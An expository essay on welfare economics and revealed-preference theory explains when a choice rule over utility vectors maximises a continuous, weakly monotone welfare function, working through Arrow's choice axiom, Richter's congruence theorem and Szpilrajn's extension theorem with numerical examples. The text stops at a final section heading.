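# When a choice rule maximises a monotone welfare function

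## What does it mean for a choice rule to maximise welfare?

Welfare economics and bargaining theory both study how a group chooses, or ought to choose, an outcome when its members want different things. A common simplification is to consider only how well off an outcome leaves each person. An outcome then becomes a utility vector, a list of numbers with one entry per person, and a choice problem becomes a feasible set, the set of utility vectors the group could bring about. A choice rule F is defined on a collection of feasible sets, called its domain. It assigns to each set X in the domain a nonempty subset F(X), the vectors that are acceptable from X. Often F(X) contains a single vector, but it can contain several if there are ties.

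Many familiar choice rules maximise a welfare function W, which assigns a number to each utility vector. Such a rule selects the feasible vectors with the highest number. Defining a rule from a welfare function is easier than determining whether a given rule maximises any welfare function, knowing only what it selects from each feasible set.

### One feasible set, three rules

Suppose two people can agree on (10, 1), (6, 3) or (4, 4), where the first number is person 1's utility and the second is person 2's. They can also throw utility away, so any nonnegative vector that is no larger in either coordinate than one of these three is feasible too. The feasible set is the comprehensive hull of the three vectors, written cmp{(10, 1), (6, 3), (4, 4)}. On a graph, it is a staircase shape made of three overlapping rectangles, each with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at one of the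 three vectors.

| Option | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The sum, which is the utilitarian welfare function, is largest at (10, 1). The product is largest at (6, 3), and the minimum, the welfare function of the maximin rule associated with John Rawls, is largest at (4, 4). Every other vector in the hull scores below the winning corner, so each function yields a single choice. Three welfare functions, then, give three different rules. (Adding two people's utilities, or asking which is smaller, makes sense only if the numbers share a scale. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, assumes outright that they do.)

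Now consider a rule that isn't defined by a welfare function. A mediator selects (6, 3) from the hull above as a compromise. Then (10, 1) becomes unavailable, and the mediator selects (4, 4) from cmp{(6, 3), (4, 4)} because person 1 no longer has a large prize to be compensated for. This is reasonable enough, but if the mediator were maximising some W, with (6, 3) the only maximiser the first time and (4, 4) the only maximiser the second, then W(6, 3) would have to be both greater and less than W(4, 4), which is impossible. So requiring a rule to maximise a welfare function excludes some rules. Richter's theorem, the general result on when choices come from a single ordering, extends the same kind of contradiction to longer chains of choices.

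### What the feasible sets look like

Whether a welfare function exists depends partly on the sets from which the rule has to choose, and three properties of sets matter throughout.

A set of utility vectors is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points. As Nash (1950) explains in *The Bargaining Problem*, compactness is useful because a continuous function always attains a maximum on a compact set. The set of all nonnegative vectors whose sum is strictly less than 11 is not compact, and no vector in it maximises the sum, because there is always another with a slightly larger sum.

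A set is comprehensive if, whenever it contains a vector, it also contains every nonnegative vector that is no larger in any coordinate. The staircase above is comprehensive by construction. In bargaining theory, the origin usually represents the outcome if talks fail, so comprehensiveness means that the parties can discard gains down to that level. Nakamura allows vectors in which someone gets exactly zero, but *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) uses only strictly positive vectors and takes comprehensive hulls within that smaller space.

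A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Nash gets convexity from lotteries. If the two people may toss a coin between (10, 1) and (4, 4), and each values a lottery at its expected utility, the coin toss is worth (7, 2.5) to them. That vector is not in the staircase, since (10, 1) gives person 2 less than 2.5 and the other two options give person 1 less than 7. In this example the three options all lie on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 12, so lotteries only fill in the steps up to that line, and the sum, the product and the minimum keep their old maximisers.

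In other examples, the product has more than one maximiser. In cmp{(6, 3), (3, 6)} it is 18 at both corners, so a rule that maximises it must select both. If lotteries are allowed, (4.5, 4.5) becomes feasible, with a product of 20.25, and is the only choice. Nash points out that the product has a unique maximiser on a convex set, but without convexity there can be ties. In *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) give the example of cmp{(3, 12), (6, 6), (9, 4)}, where all three corners have a product of 36. They also give reasons not to assume convexity: lotteries may be unavailable, people may not evaluate them by expected utility, and some economic settings, such as the duopoly with unequal marginal costs that Robert Bishop studied in 1960, produce nonconvex sets.

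### Orderings, functions and monotonicity

A welfare ordering is a ranking of utility vectors that is complete (any two vectors can be compared) and transitive (if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z). A welfare function W represents the ordering if W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when x ranks at least as high as y.

Every welfare function induces an ordering, but different functions can induce the same one. For example, the product and the sum of logarithms rank positive vectors the same way, so they lead to the same choices from every feasible set. Choices can therefore reveal at most an ordering, and which function we use to represent it is a matter of convenience.

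Some orderings cannot be represented by any function W. The standard example is the lexicographic order, which ranks outcomes by how much person 1 gets and considers person 2's amount only to break ties. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* (Peters and Wakker, 1991) also uses this example. The corresponding rule makes definite choices, but no W fits them. To see why, take any positive number a.

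- From cmp{(a, 2)} the rule selects (a, 2) and not (a, 1), so W(a, 2) > W(a, 1).
- For any b larger than a, it selects (b, 1) from cmp{(b, 1), (a, 2)}, so W(b, 1) > W(a, 2).

Each value of a thus has its own gap on the number line, from W(a, 1) to W(a, 2), and the gaps for different values never overlap. Every gap contains a rational number. But there are only countably many rational numbers and uncountably many values of a, so there cannot be a separate gap for each value. Requiring a welfare function is therefore stronger than requiring an ordering, and requiring a continuous welfare function, whose value changes only slightly when utilities change slightly, is stronger still.

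Monotonicity connects W with people's welfare, and it has two forms. W is weakly monotone if W(x) > W(y) whenever every person is strictly better off in x than in y. It is strongly monotone if W(x) > W(y) whenever at least one person is strictly better off in x than in y and nobody is worse off. The sum is strongly monotone. The minimum is only weakly monotone. Moving from (4, 3) to (6, 3) helps person 1 and harms nobody, but the minimum stays at 3. The product is strongly monotone on strictly positive vectors but not on vectors that can contain zeros, since (3, 0) and (5, 0) both have a product of zero.

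Each form of monotonicity corresponds to a condition on choice rules. Under weak Pareto optimality, a rule never selects a vector when another feasible vector is better for everyone. Under strong Pareto optimality, it never selects a vector when another feasible one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A rule that maximises a weakly monotone function W satisfies the weak condition, because a vector that is better for everyone has a higher W. By the same argument, a rule that maximises a strongly monotone function satisfies the strong condition.

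The maximin rule shows the difference. From cmp{(6, 3)} it selects every vector (t, 3) with t between 3 and 6, including (3, 3), which gives person 1 three units less than (6, 3) without benefiting person 2. Nakamura does not impose strong Pareto optimality because it would rule out maximin. But weak Pareto optimality alone is rather lax. The egalitarian solution, which selects the highest feasible vector at which everyone has the same utility, picks only (3, 3) from that set and rejects (6, 3). It still satisfies weak Pareto optimality, because (6, 3) does not make person 2 better off. Nakamura finds it hard to justify a rule that excludes every strictly efficient outcome, and such a rule does seem hard to defend unless one values equality for its own sake.

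Nakada and Nakamura's efficiency axiom lies between the two. It requires weak Pareto optimality and also requires the rule to select any feasible vector that is at least as good for everyone as a selected one. Maximin satisfies the axiom, since it selects both (3, 3) and (6, 3), but the egalitarian solution violates it.

### All the maximisers, or only some of them

"F maximises W" could mean either of two things. On the exact reading, F(X) is the whole set of maximisers of W on X, for every X in the domain:

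F(X) = {x in X : W(x) ≥ W(y) for every y in X}.

On the inclusive reading, everything in F(X) must be a maximiser, but F(X) may leave some maximisers out. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, call the inclusive version "rationalising" and the exact version "strictly rationalising". In bargaining theory, "rationalising" on its own usually has the exact sense, as in Xu and Yoshihara's definition.

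Without further conditions, the inclusive reading is empty. If W is constant, every vector in every feasible set is a maximiser, so any rule selects only maximisers. Nishimura and colleagues make the same observation about a preference that treats all alternatives as equally good. The reading therefore has content only if W is not allowed to be constant, and monotonicity rules that out. In consumer theory, a weaker condition called local non-satiation is enough. It requires that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is a better one. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state Afriat's theorem, the main result on finite records of purchases, for utility functions that satisfy this condition.

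Even when W must be monotone, the inclusive reading allows choices that no W fits exactly. Consider again the mediator who selected (6, 3) from the large set and (4, 4) from the smaller one. The function W(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ is continuous and strongly monotone, and it equals 12 at all three options. On the inclusive reading, the mediator maximised this function both times and broke the tie differently. Ties can no longer explain the choices if the mediator also selects (6, 3) from cmp{(6, 3), (5, 5)}. That choice requires W(6, 3) ≥ W(5, 5), and weak monotonicity gives W(5, 5) > W(4, 4). But the earlier choice of (4, 4) when (6, 3) was available requires W(4, 4) ≥ W(6, 3). No weakly monotone function satisfies all three inequalities.

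The exact reading is not empty in this way, since a constant W would fit only the rule that selects everything. But it still needs monotonicity, for a different reason. Define W to be the common utility level when everyone's utility is equal, and −1 otherwise. The egalitarian solution maximises this function exactly on every compact and comprehensive set. But W is −1 at (6, 5) and 1 at (1, 1), so it is hardly a measure of how well the two people are doing. The minimum is a much more sensible function, but it fits the egalitarian solution only inclusively. On cmp{(6, 3)}, the solution selects only (3, 3), while every point from (3, 3) to (6, 3) maximises the minimum.

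The efficiency axiom excludes such cases. Suppose W fits an efficient rule exactly and x is better than y for everyone. The rule selects something from cmp{x}, and x is at least as good for everyone as anything in that set, so by the second clause the rule selects x. By the first clause it does not select y. Hence W(x) > W(y), and W is weakly monotone.

The appropriate reading depends on what it means to leave a vector out. Nishimura and colleagues recommend the exact reading when there is good reason to think that unchosen alternatives are strictly worse. A shopper who buys one basket may have been indifferent between it and another, and we cannot tell from the purchase. A choice rule in the present sense, by contrast, lists every acceptable outcome in F(X), so it has rejected any vector it leaves out.

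### From consumers to groups

The question began in the theory of consumer demand. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild that theory on observed choices and free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalls that he was reacting against economists who insisted that people maximise utility and, when asked what utility was, replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson wanted to know which patterns of prices and purchases the hypothesis ruled out. A shopper who buys x when y is affordable reveals a preference for x over y, and should not reveal the opposite on another occasion.

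Samuelson complained in the same lecture that neither side of the debate over whether firms maximise profits asked what observable difference it makes whether some function is being maximised. He was also careful not to read intention into the language of maximising. A physicist can describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a certain integral without supposing that the ball deliberates.

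The problem arose separately in bargaining theory. Nash's 1950 paper concerned two people who can gain by cooperating, with each person's utility from no agreement set to zero. He listed conditions that a fair bargain should meet, rather than starting from a welfare function, and derived from them that the solution maximises the product of the two gains. In his illustration, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which by Nash's figures leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger total but a product of only 56.

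One of Nash's conditions resembles Samuelson's. If the parties would agree on a point from a large set of possible bargains, they should still agree on it when the set shrinks but the point remains. The mediator with the three options violates this condition. Peters and Wakker read Nash's defence of it as treating the two bargainers as a single decision unit that should choose according to a group preference.

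They therefore put the two theories into one framework, where a budget set corresponds to a bargaining problem and a consumer's demand function to a bargaining solution. Agreements reveal the bargainers' preferences as a group, just as purchases reveal a shopper's preferences. For convex sets and single-valued rules, their main results give conditions under which bargainers reach a compromise "as if maximizing a group utility function". The "as if" matters as much here as it did for the rolling ball, and perhaps more, because a group has no single mind to hold the preference.

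Xu and Yoshihara list two other ways to read a bargaining solution. It may express the majority preferences of a committee charged with finding a fair arbitration scheme, or it may be the recommendation of a benevolent planner who observes everyone's utility and has no stake in the result. The mathematics is the same on all three readings, but they differ in whose ranking the function W would describe. Thinking of W as a judgement that somebody actually holds is at all natural only on the planner reading.

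*Revealed group preferences on non-convex choice problems* (Ok and Zhou, 1999) extended the inquiry beyond convex sets to domains that include staircases like the one above. Nakada and Nakamura adapt Ok and Zhou's result in a lemma that identifies which efficient and continuous rules maximise a continuous, weakly monotone welfare ordering.

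## When do choices come from a single ordering?

In the lemma that Nakada and Nakamura adapt from Ok and Zhou, the ordering is complete, transitive, continuous and weakly monotone. Continuity and monotonicity require options such as utility vectors, where one option can be close to another or better for everyone. Completeness and transitivity apply to options of any kind, including job candidates or dishes on a menu, so it is easiest to start with them. Suppose the options a, b, c and so on have no structure. When does some complete and transitive ordering rationalise a choice rule F, so that F(X) always consists of exactly the top-ranked options in X?

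### Arrow's choice axiom

Suppose such an ordering exists and X shrinks to a smaller set Y. If some of the top-ranked options in X are still feasible, they are top-ranked in Y as well, and nothing else in Y ranks as high. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow used this as an axiom. For any two sets in the domain with Y ⊆ X,

if F(X) ∩ Y is nonempty, then F(Y) = F(X) ∩ Y.

The equation combines two requirements, which Nakada and Nakamura also state as separate axioms.

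- The Chernoff axiom requires F(X) ∩ Y ⊆ F(Y). If the rule selects an option from X and the option is still feasible in Y, the rule selects it from Y too.
- The dual Chernoff axiom requires F(Y) ⊆ F(X) ∩ Y whenever F(X) ∩ Y is nonempty. If the rule selects two options together from Y and one of them from X, it must select the other from X as well.

The mediator who moved from (6, 3) to (4, 4) when (10, 1) became unavailable violates the Chernoff axiom. A mediator violates the dual axiom if she selects both (6, 3) and (3, 6) from cmp{(6, 3), (3, 6)} but selects only (6, 3) once (4, 4) becomes feasible. No fixed ordering can rank the two vectors equally in the first case and (6, 3) higher in the second. Both axioms have critics, but any rule that maximises an ordering must satisfy them.

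*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Wakker, 1989) proposes the more descriptive names "non-increasing eligibility" for the Chernoff axiom and "non-decreasing eligibility" for its dual. Under the Chernoff axiom, an option never becomes more eligible as the feasible set grows. Under the dual axiom, it never becomes less eligible unless no option from the smaller set is chosen from the larger one.

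Only the dual axiom depends on transitivity. The Chernoff axiom holds without it, because an option at least as good as everything in X is also at least as good as everything in any part of X. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, questions whether indifference is transitive, using the example of a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar but cannot taste very small differences. Suppose cups x, y and z contain slightly increasing amounts of sugar, and the drinker cannot tell x from y, or y from z, but can tell x from z and prefers x. The drinker then accepts either cup from {x, y}, either cup from {y, z}, only x from {x, z}, and x or y from {x, y, z}. These choices satisfy the Chernoff axiom. They violate the dual axiom, because y and z are both acceptable in {y, z} but only y is acceptable when x is added.

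If F always selects exactly one option, both axioms reduce to Nash's condition on shrinking sets, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Arrow's impossibility theorem uses a different condition with the same name, which concerns how a social ranking depends on individual rankings. Wakker adds the word "individual" to the name of the choice condition to distinguish the two.

### The weak axiom

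Arrow's choice axiom applies only when one feasible set contains the other. The weak axiom of revealed preference, which comes from Samuelson's idea about shoppers, applies to any two sets that share a pair of options. An option x is directly revealed preferred to y if the rule selects x from some set that contains y, and strictly so if the rule also rejects y from that set. Under the weak axiom, if x is directly revealed preferred to y, then y is not strictly revealed preferred to x. So if X and Z both contain x and y, and the rule selects x from X and y from Z, it must also select x from Z. Border counts four ways of extending Samuelson's wording to rules that can select several options. The version above is the most common, and all four are equivalent for single-valued rules.

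The weak axiom implies Arrow's choice axiom, as Wakker shows, but the converse can fail. Suppose the domain contains only {a, b, c}, from which the rule selects a, and {a, b, d}, from which it selects b. Neither set contains the other, so the rule satisfies Arrow's axiom trivially, but it violates the weak axiom. If {a, b} is also in the domain, the rule can't satisfy Arrow's axiom, which would require it to select only a from {a, b} because of the first set and only b because of the second.

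The same argument works whenever the domain contains every nonempty intersection of two of its sets. If the rule selects x from X and y from Z, and both options lie in X ∩ Z, then F(X ∩ Z) must equal both F(X) ∩ Z and F(Z) ∩ X, so x belongs to F(Z). The intersection of two compact, comprehensive sets is also compact and comprehensive, so the two axioms are equivalent for a rule defined on all such sets of utility vectors.

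### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the domain contains every set of two or three options, possibly along with other sets. Then, by Arrow's theorem of 1959, three conditions are equivalent: an ordering rationalises F, F satisfies Arrow's choice axiom, and F satisfies the weak axiom. Arrow assumed that the domain includes all finite sets. Amartya Sen later observed that pairs and triples are enough, as Bossert and Suzumura (2009) recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*.

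In the proof, x ranks at least as high as y if the rule selects x from {x, y}, possibly along with y. This ranking is complete because the rule selects something from every pair.

To check that the ranking is transitive, suppose a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. The rule must select something from {a, b, c}. If it selects c, then Arrow's axiom, applied to {b, c}, implies that it also selects b, since it selects b from that pair. If it selects b, the same reasoning applied to {a, b} implies that it selects a. So in every case the rule selects a from the triple. Wakker calls this a "domino" argument. By the Chernoff axiom, the rule then selects a from {a, c}, so a ranks at least as high as c.

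We still need to check that the ordering gives the right choices from larger sets. If the rule selects x from X, then by the Chernoff axiom it selects x from {x, y} for every y in X, so x is top-ranked. Conversely, suppose x is top-ranked in X, and let z be any option the rule selects from X. The rule selects x from {x, z}, so by the dual axiom it must select both x and z from X.

In this proof, Arrow's axiom makes the revealed ranking an ordering and makes that ordering fit the choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) shows that neither property implies the other. Suppose a rule selects a from {a, b, c}, b from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and a from {a, c}. Revealed preference ranks a and b equally, because each is chosen when the other is available, and ranks c below them, because c is never chosen. This is an ordering, but it doesn't fit the choices,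 because its top-ranked options in {a, b, c} are a and b, and the rule selects only a.

### A cycle of three options

The opposite failure, in which the revealed ranking fits every choice without being an ordering, can occur when the domain lacks triples. Suppose the domain consists of three pairs, and the rule selects

- a from {a, b},
- b from {b, c},
- c from {a, c}.

Each pair of options appears together in only one set, so no two choices can violate the weak axiom. Arrow's choice axiom holds trivially, because none of the sets contains another. But no ordering rationalises these choices, because it would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a.

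Majority voting can produce this pattern. Suppose three people vote on each pair of the vectors a = (3, 1, 2), b = (2, 3, 1) and c = (1, 2, 3), and each person votes for the vector that gives them more utility. Persons 1 and 3 vote for a against b, persons 1 and 2 for b against c, and persons 2 and 3 for c against a. Bossert and Suzumura repeat an example from Howard Raiffa in which one person's preferences show the same pattern. Mr Jones compares three properties by counting the characteristics, such as cost, space and location, on which each is better, and he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An estate agent can then charge him a small premium to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A, leaving him with the original property and less money.

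If the domain also contains {a, b, c}, no choice from it satisfies Arrow's axiom. Selecting a would require selecting a from {a, c}, where the rule selects only c, and selecting b or c leads to a similar contradiction. This is why Arrow's theorem assumes that the domain contains triples.

Cycles can also be longer. Suppose a hundred options are arranged in a circle, the domain contains only the hundred pairs of neighbours, and the rule chooses each option over the next one clockwise. These choices form a cycle, although any 99 of them fit a single ordering. A condition that compares only two or three choices at a time therefore cannot guarantee an ordering on every domain.

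How much this matters depends on whether we can assume a rich domain. Sen argued that if the weak axiom is a principle of choice rather than a hypothesis to test, there is no reason to apply it only to the budget sets that shoppers face. Suzumura (2006), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, which reprints a 1976 paper, grants this but sees no specific reason to include all finite sets either, and considers the assumption behind Arrow's result rather strong. Border thinks it depends on the purpose of the theory. Theorems that need every pair and triple are useless for testing real data, but for group decisions the axioms serve as standards of consistency, and we can reasonably ask what a group would choose from sets it will never face.

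That second purpose is closer to the one here, but Arrow's theorem does not cover utility vectors with free disposal. The set {(6, 3), (4, 4)} is not comprehensive, so it cannot be a feasible set in such a domain, however many hypothetical problems we allow. Nakada and Nakamura explain that Ok and Zhou's result needs efficiency and continuity as additional axioms because of this difference in domains.

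### Congruence

Marcel Richter's solution was to follow chains of choices of any length. Say that x is linked to y if a finite sequence of arrows leads from x to y, each one a direct revealed preference. Richter's congruence condition requires the following:

if x is linked to y, the rule selects y from X, and x is feasible in X, then the rule selects x from X.

With chains of only one arrow, congruence is the weak axiom. With longer chains, it also excludes the cycle of three, where a is linked to c through b. The rule selects only c from {a, c}, but congruence requires it to select a as well.

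The arrows in a chain need not be strict. If the coffee drinker only ever faces pairs of cups, and accepts both from {x, y}, both from {y, z}, and only x from {x, z}, then no ordering fits these choices, because it would have to rank x and y equally, y and z equally, and x above z. The choices violate congruence, since z is linked to x through y but the drinker rejects z from {x, z}. The strong axiom (SARP) can be stated for rules with ties as a ban on chains of strict arrows from one option to another that has an arrow back to the first. The drinker's choices satisfy this version of SARP, because the only strict arrow runs from x to z and there is no arrow from z to x. The two conditions are equivalent for single-valued rules, which is why SARP is sufficient in the theory of bargaining solutions that select one point.

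Wakker gives a picture of congruence that may be easier to remember. Whenever a sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point, every arrow in it must be reversible. Cycles are therefore allowed only among options that the rule treats as equally good.

### Richter's theorem

Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, proved that some complete and transitive ordering rationalises F if and only if F satisfies congruence. The theorem holds for any nonempty set of options and any domain of nonempty feasible sets. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recovers the theorem as a special case and credits Richter as the first to characterise rationalisable choice in this abstract setting.

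For the easy direction, suppose an ordering rationalises F. Every arrow leads from an option to one that ranks no higher, and by transitivity so does every chain. If x is in X, x is linked to y, and the rule selects y from X, then x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as everything in X. So x is top-ranked in X, and the rule selects it.

For the other direction, we assume congruence and construct the ordering. We write x R y when x is directly revealed preferred to y. We write x R* y when x and y are the same option or a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x to y, so R* is the transitive closure of R with every option also related to itself. R* is transitive because joining two chains gives a longer chain.

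R* already fits the choices. If the rule selects x from X, then R* links x to everything in X. Conversely, if x belongs to X and R* links it to everything in X, then R* links it to some option the rule selects, so by congruence the rule selects x too. But R* may be incomplete. If the domain consists of {a, b} and {c, d}, and the rule selects a from the first set and c from the second, then R* does not compare a or b with c or d.

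Edward Szpilrajn's extension theorem of 1930 shows that such gaps can be filled. In the form needed here, it states that any reflexive and transitive relation has a complete and transitive extension that preserves strict preferences. If x originally ranks at least as high as y, but y does not rank at least as high as x, then x ranks strictly above y in the extension. Border points out that the theorem would be trivial without this requirement, because we could extend any relation by declaring all options equal.

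The proof of Szpilrajn's theorem starts with two options u and v that the relation does not compare, and places u above v. Transitivity then requires x to rank at least as high as y whenever x already ranked at least as high as u, and v already ranked at least as high as y. These additions cannot reverse a strict preference. Suppose x was strictly above y and the additions put y at least as high as x. Then y already ranked at least as high as u, and v at least as high as x. Since x was above y, transitivity implies that v already ranked at least as high as u, which contradicts the assumption that the relation did not compare them. A similar argument shows that the enlarged relation is transitive.

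With finitely many options, we can repeat this step until no gaps are left. With infinitely many, Bossert and Suzumura use Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory equivalent to the axiom of choice. If one of any two extensions in a collection contains the other, the union of the collection is also an extension. Zorn's lemma then guarantees that there is an extension we cannot enlarge. This extension must be complete, since otherwise we could enlarge it by filling another gap.

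By Szpilrajn's theorem, R* extends to an ordering that preserves both its weak and its strict rankings. If the rule selects x from X, then x ranks at least as high as everything in X under R*, and so under the extension. If the rule rejects x from X and selects z, there is an arrow from z to x. Congruence would require the rule to select x if x were linked to z, so x is not linked to z. Hence z is strictly above x under R*, and so under the extension, which means x is not top-ranked. The top-ranked options in X are therefore exactly the ones the rule selects.

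The ordering is usually not unique. In the example with {a, b} and {c, d}, we could put a and b above c and d, below them, or interleave the two pairs, and the choices from both sets would be the same. With infinitely many options, the proof does not show how to construct the extension, because Zorn's lemma establishes only that one exists.

### Hansson and Suzumura on general domains

In 1968 Bengt Hansson published a different condition that works on any domain and concerns cycles of feasible sets rather than cycles of options. It applies to any sequence of sets X₁, ..., Xₙ in which each set contains something the rule selects from the next, and the last contains something the rule selects from the first. Hansson requires that Xₖ ∩ F(Xₖ₊₁) = F(Xₖ) ∩ Xₖ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair. In the cycle of three options, {a, b} and {b, c} overlap at b, which the rule selects from {b, c} but not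 from {a, b}, so the condition fails. Suzumura proved in 1976 that Hansson's condition is equivalent to congruence, and Wakker later derived Hansson's theorem from Richter's.

Suzumura also restated, for general choice rules, the axiom that Hendrik Houthakker proposed for consumers in 1950. In this version, if x is linked to y, there can be no strict arrow from y to x. This condition is again equivalent to congruence, and Suzumura concluded that it, rather than SARP, is the proper general form of Houthakker's idea.

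Another of Suzumura's results strengthens Szpilrajn's theorem by replacing its assumption of transitivity with a weaker condition. Suzumura showed that a relation has a complete and transitive extension that preserves its strict preferences if and only if it contains no cycle with a strict preference in it. Such cycles are exactly the ones that let the estate agent take money from Mr Jones.

### What the ordering may lack

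Richter's theorem is general because it assumes nothing about the options. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) remark in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that continuity and monotonicity are not meaningful in the theorem's setting. When the options are utility vectors, the theorem does not use that information, and the ordering it provides may be strange.

An ordering that generates the choices need not be monotone. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1001 and $1001 to $1. This person's choices satisfy congruence because they come from an ordering. A rule that always selects the utility vectors with the smallest sum also satisfies congruence, but on a comprehensive set containing the origin, nobody gets anything. Even when the choices are sensible, the ordering that extends R* may not be. If no feasible set in the domain contains (1, 1)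 or (2, 2), R* does not compare them, and by Szpilrajn's theorem, an ordering that extends R* can rank (1, 1) above (2, 2). Nishimura and colleagues strengthen congruence to obtain a monotone ordering, and later prove a version with a continuous utility function.

The lexicographic rule, which puts person 1 first, is monotone but not continuous. It ranks (1 + 1/k, 0) above (1, 5) for every positive whole number k. As k grows, the first vector approaches (1, 0), which the rule ranks below (1, 5). The rule satisfies congruence because it maximises an ordering, yet no real-valued function W fits its choices from comprehensive hulls. Choosing a different ordering in Richter's proof would not produce such a function, because the argument about gaps on the number line uses only the choices.

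The same ordering causes no such difficulty on another domain. Border points out that a shopper with lexicographic preferences over two goods, facing positive prices, spends everything on good 1. A shopper who maximises the continuous function W(x) = x₁ does the same, so W fits the lexicographic shopper's choices even though no utility function represents the lexicographic ordering.

The problem can remain even with budget sets. Border adapts an example of Richter's in which the shopper ranks bundles by the total quantity x₁ + x₂ and breaks ties in favour of good 2. When both prices are 1 and income is m, the shopper buys (0, m) and rejects (m, 0), so any W that fits the choices must have W(0, m) > W(m, 0). For any n > m, if income is 1 and the prices of goods 1 and 2 are 1/n and 1/m, the shopper buys (n, 0) although (0, m) is affordable, so W(n, 0) > W(0, m). Each positive m must therefore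 have its own gap between W(m, 0) and W(0, m), and since these gaps cannot overlap, no real-valued function fits these choices either.

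## Which axioms guarantee a continuous, weakly monotone welfare function?

Arrow's proof compares x with y by what the rule selects from {x, y}, which is not a feasible set when people can throw utility away. The comprehensive hull cmp{x, y} can replace the pair as long as the extra vectors, each no better for anyone than x or no better for anyone than y, never change the comparison. An efficiency axiom ensures this, and Arrow's argument then carries over almost unchanged. The lexicographic rule shows that the resulting ordering may still have no welfare function, so we also need continuity.

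### The axioms and the theorem

The domain consists of all nonempty, compact and comprehensive sets of nonnegative utility vectors. x ≥ y means that nobody is worse off in x than in y, and x ≫ y means that everyone is strictly better off in x. The theorem uses three axioms.

- Efficiency: if the rule selects x from X, then X contains no y with y ≫ x, and the rule also selects every x′ in X with x′ ≥ x.
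- Arrow's choice axiom, as before: if Y ⊆ X and F(X) ∩ Y is nonempty, then F(Y) = F(X) ∩ Y.
- Closed-graph continuity: if the sets X¹, X², ... converge to X, the rule selects xᵏ from Xᵏ for every k, and the vectors xᵏ converge to x, then the rule selects x from X.

Convergence of sets is defined by the Hausdorff distance. Two sets are within distance d of each other if every point of each lies within d of some point of the other. For example, cmp{(6, 3), (3, 6 − 1/k)} is at distance 1/k from the symmetric hull cmp{(6, 3), (3, 6)}, so it converges to that hull as k grows.

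In the same example, a rule that maximises the product selects only (6, 3) from each of the approximating hulls, but selects both (6, 3) and (3, 6) from the limit. Closed-graph continuity permits this because it requires limits of selected vectors to be selected, but doesn't require every vector selected from the limit set to be near vectors selected from the approximating sets. A condition that required both would exclude the product rule and most other interesting rules.

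The theorem is that F satisfies efficiency, Arrow's choice axiom and closed-graph continuity if and only if there is a continuous, weakly monotone function W such that, for every X in the domain, F(X) is the set of all maximisers of W on X.

The result goes back to Ok and Zhou, who studied the class of all compact and comprehensive choice problems. The axioms as stated above come from Nakada and Nakamura. Their Lemma 1 gives a continuous ordering rather than a function, so a small step remains to get the function.

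They consider only strictly positive vectors and require sets to be compact only relative to that space, so a feasible set may lack the boundary points at which someone gets zero. The positive vectors with x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 form such a set. The sum has no maximiser on it, because (12, 0) is missing, so the utilitarian rule isn't defined on their domain. This isn't a problem in a paper about the Nash product, which always has a maximiser there, but a general theorem about welfare functions should cover the sum. Allowing zeros makes (12, 0) feasible and removes the difficulty.

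### From choices to an ordering

Suppose F satisfies the three axioms. Say that x R y if F selects x from cmp{x, y}, whether or not it also selects y. The proof follows Nakada and Nakamura's, with some changes for the larger domain.

R is complete. The rule selects some vector z from cmp{x, y}, so z ≤ x or z ≤ y. If z ≤ x, efficiency requires the rule to select x as well, so x R y. If z ≤ y, the same reasoning gives y R x. The rule may also select other vectors, as maximin often does.

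R is monotone for the same reason that any W fitting an efficient rule must be monotone. If x ≥ y, then cmp{x, y} = cmp{x}. An efficient rule always selects x from this set, so x R y. If x ≫ y, the rule also rejects y, so x ranks strictly above y.

To see that R is transitive, suppose x R y and y R z, and let T be cmp{x, y, z}. By efficiency, the rule selects at least one of the three corners from T.

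- If it selects z, Arrow's axiom gives F(cmp{y, z}) = F(T) ∩ cmp{y, z}. Since y R z, the rule selects y from the smaller hull, so it also selects y from T.
- If it selects y, the same argument applied to cmp{x, y} shows that it selects x from T.

So the rule selects x from T in every case. By Arrow's axiom, it then selects x from the hull cmp{x, z}, so x R z. This is the domino argument from Arrow's theorem, with hulls of two and three vectors in place of pairs and triples.

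R is continuous, meaning that for each x, the sets {y | x R y} and {y | y R x} are closed. Suppose y¹, y², ... converge to y. Then the hulls cmp{x, yᵏ} converge to cmp{x, y}, because the distance between the hulls is no greater than the distance between yᵏ and y. If x R yᵏ for every k, the rule selects x from every cmp{x, yᵏ}, so by closed-graph continuity it selects x from cmp{x, y}. If yᵏ R x for every k, the rule selects yᵏ from every cmp{x, yᵏ}, so by the same axiom it selects y from cmp{x, y}. Nakada and Nakamura's definition of a continuous ordering covers only the case x R yᵏ. A continuous function requires both cases, but the second needs no further assumption.

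### Why the ordering fits every choice

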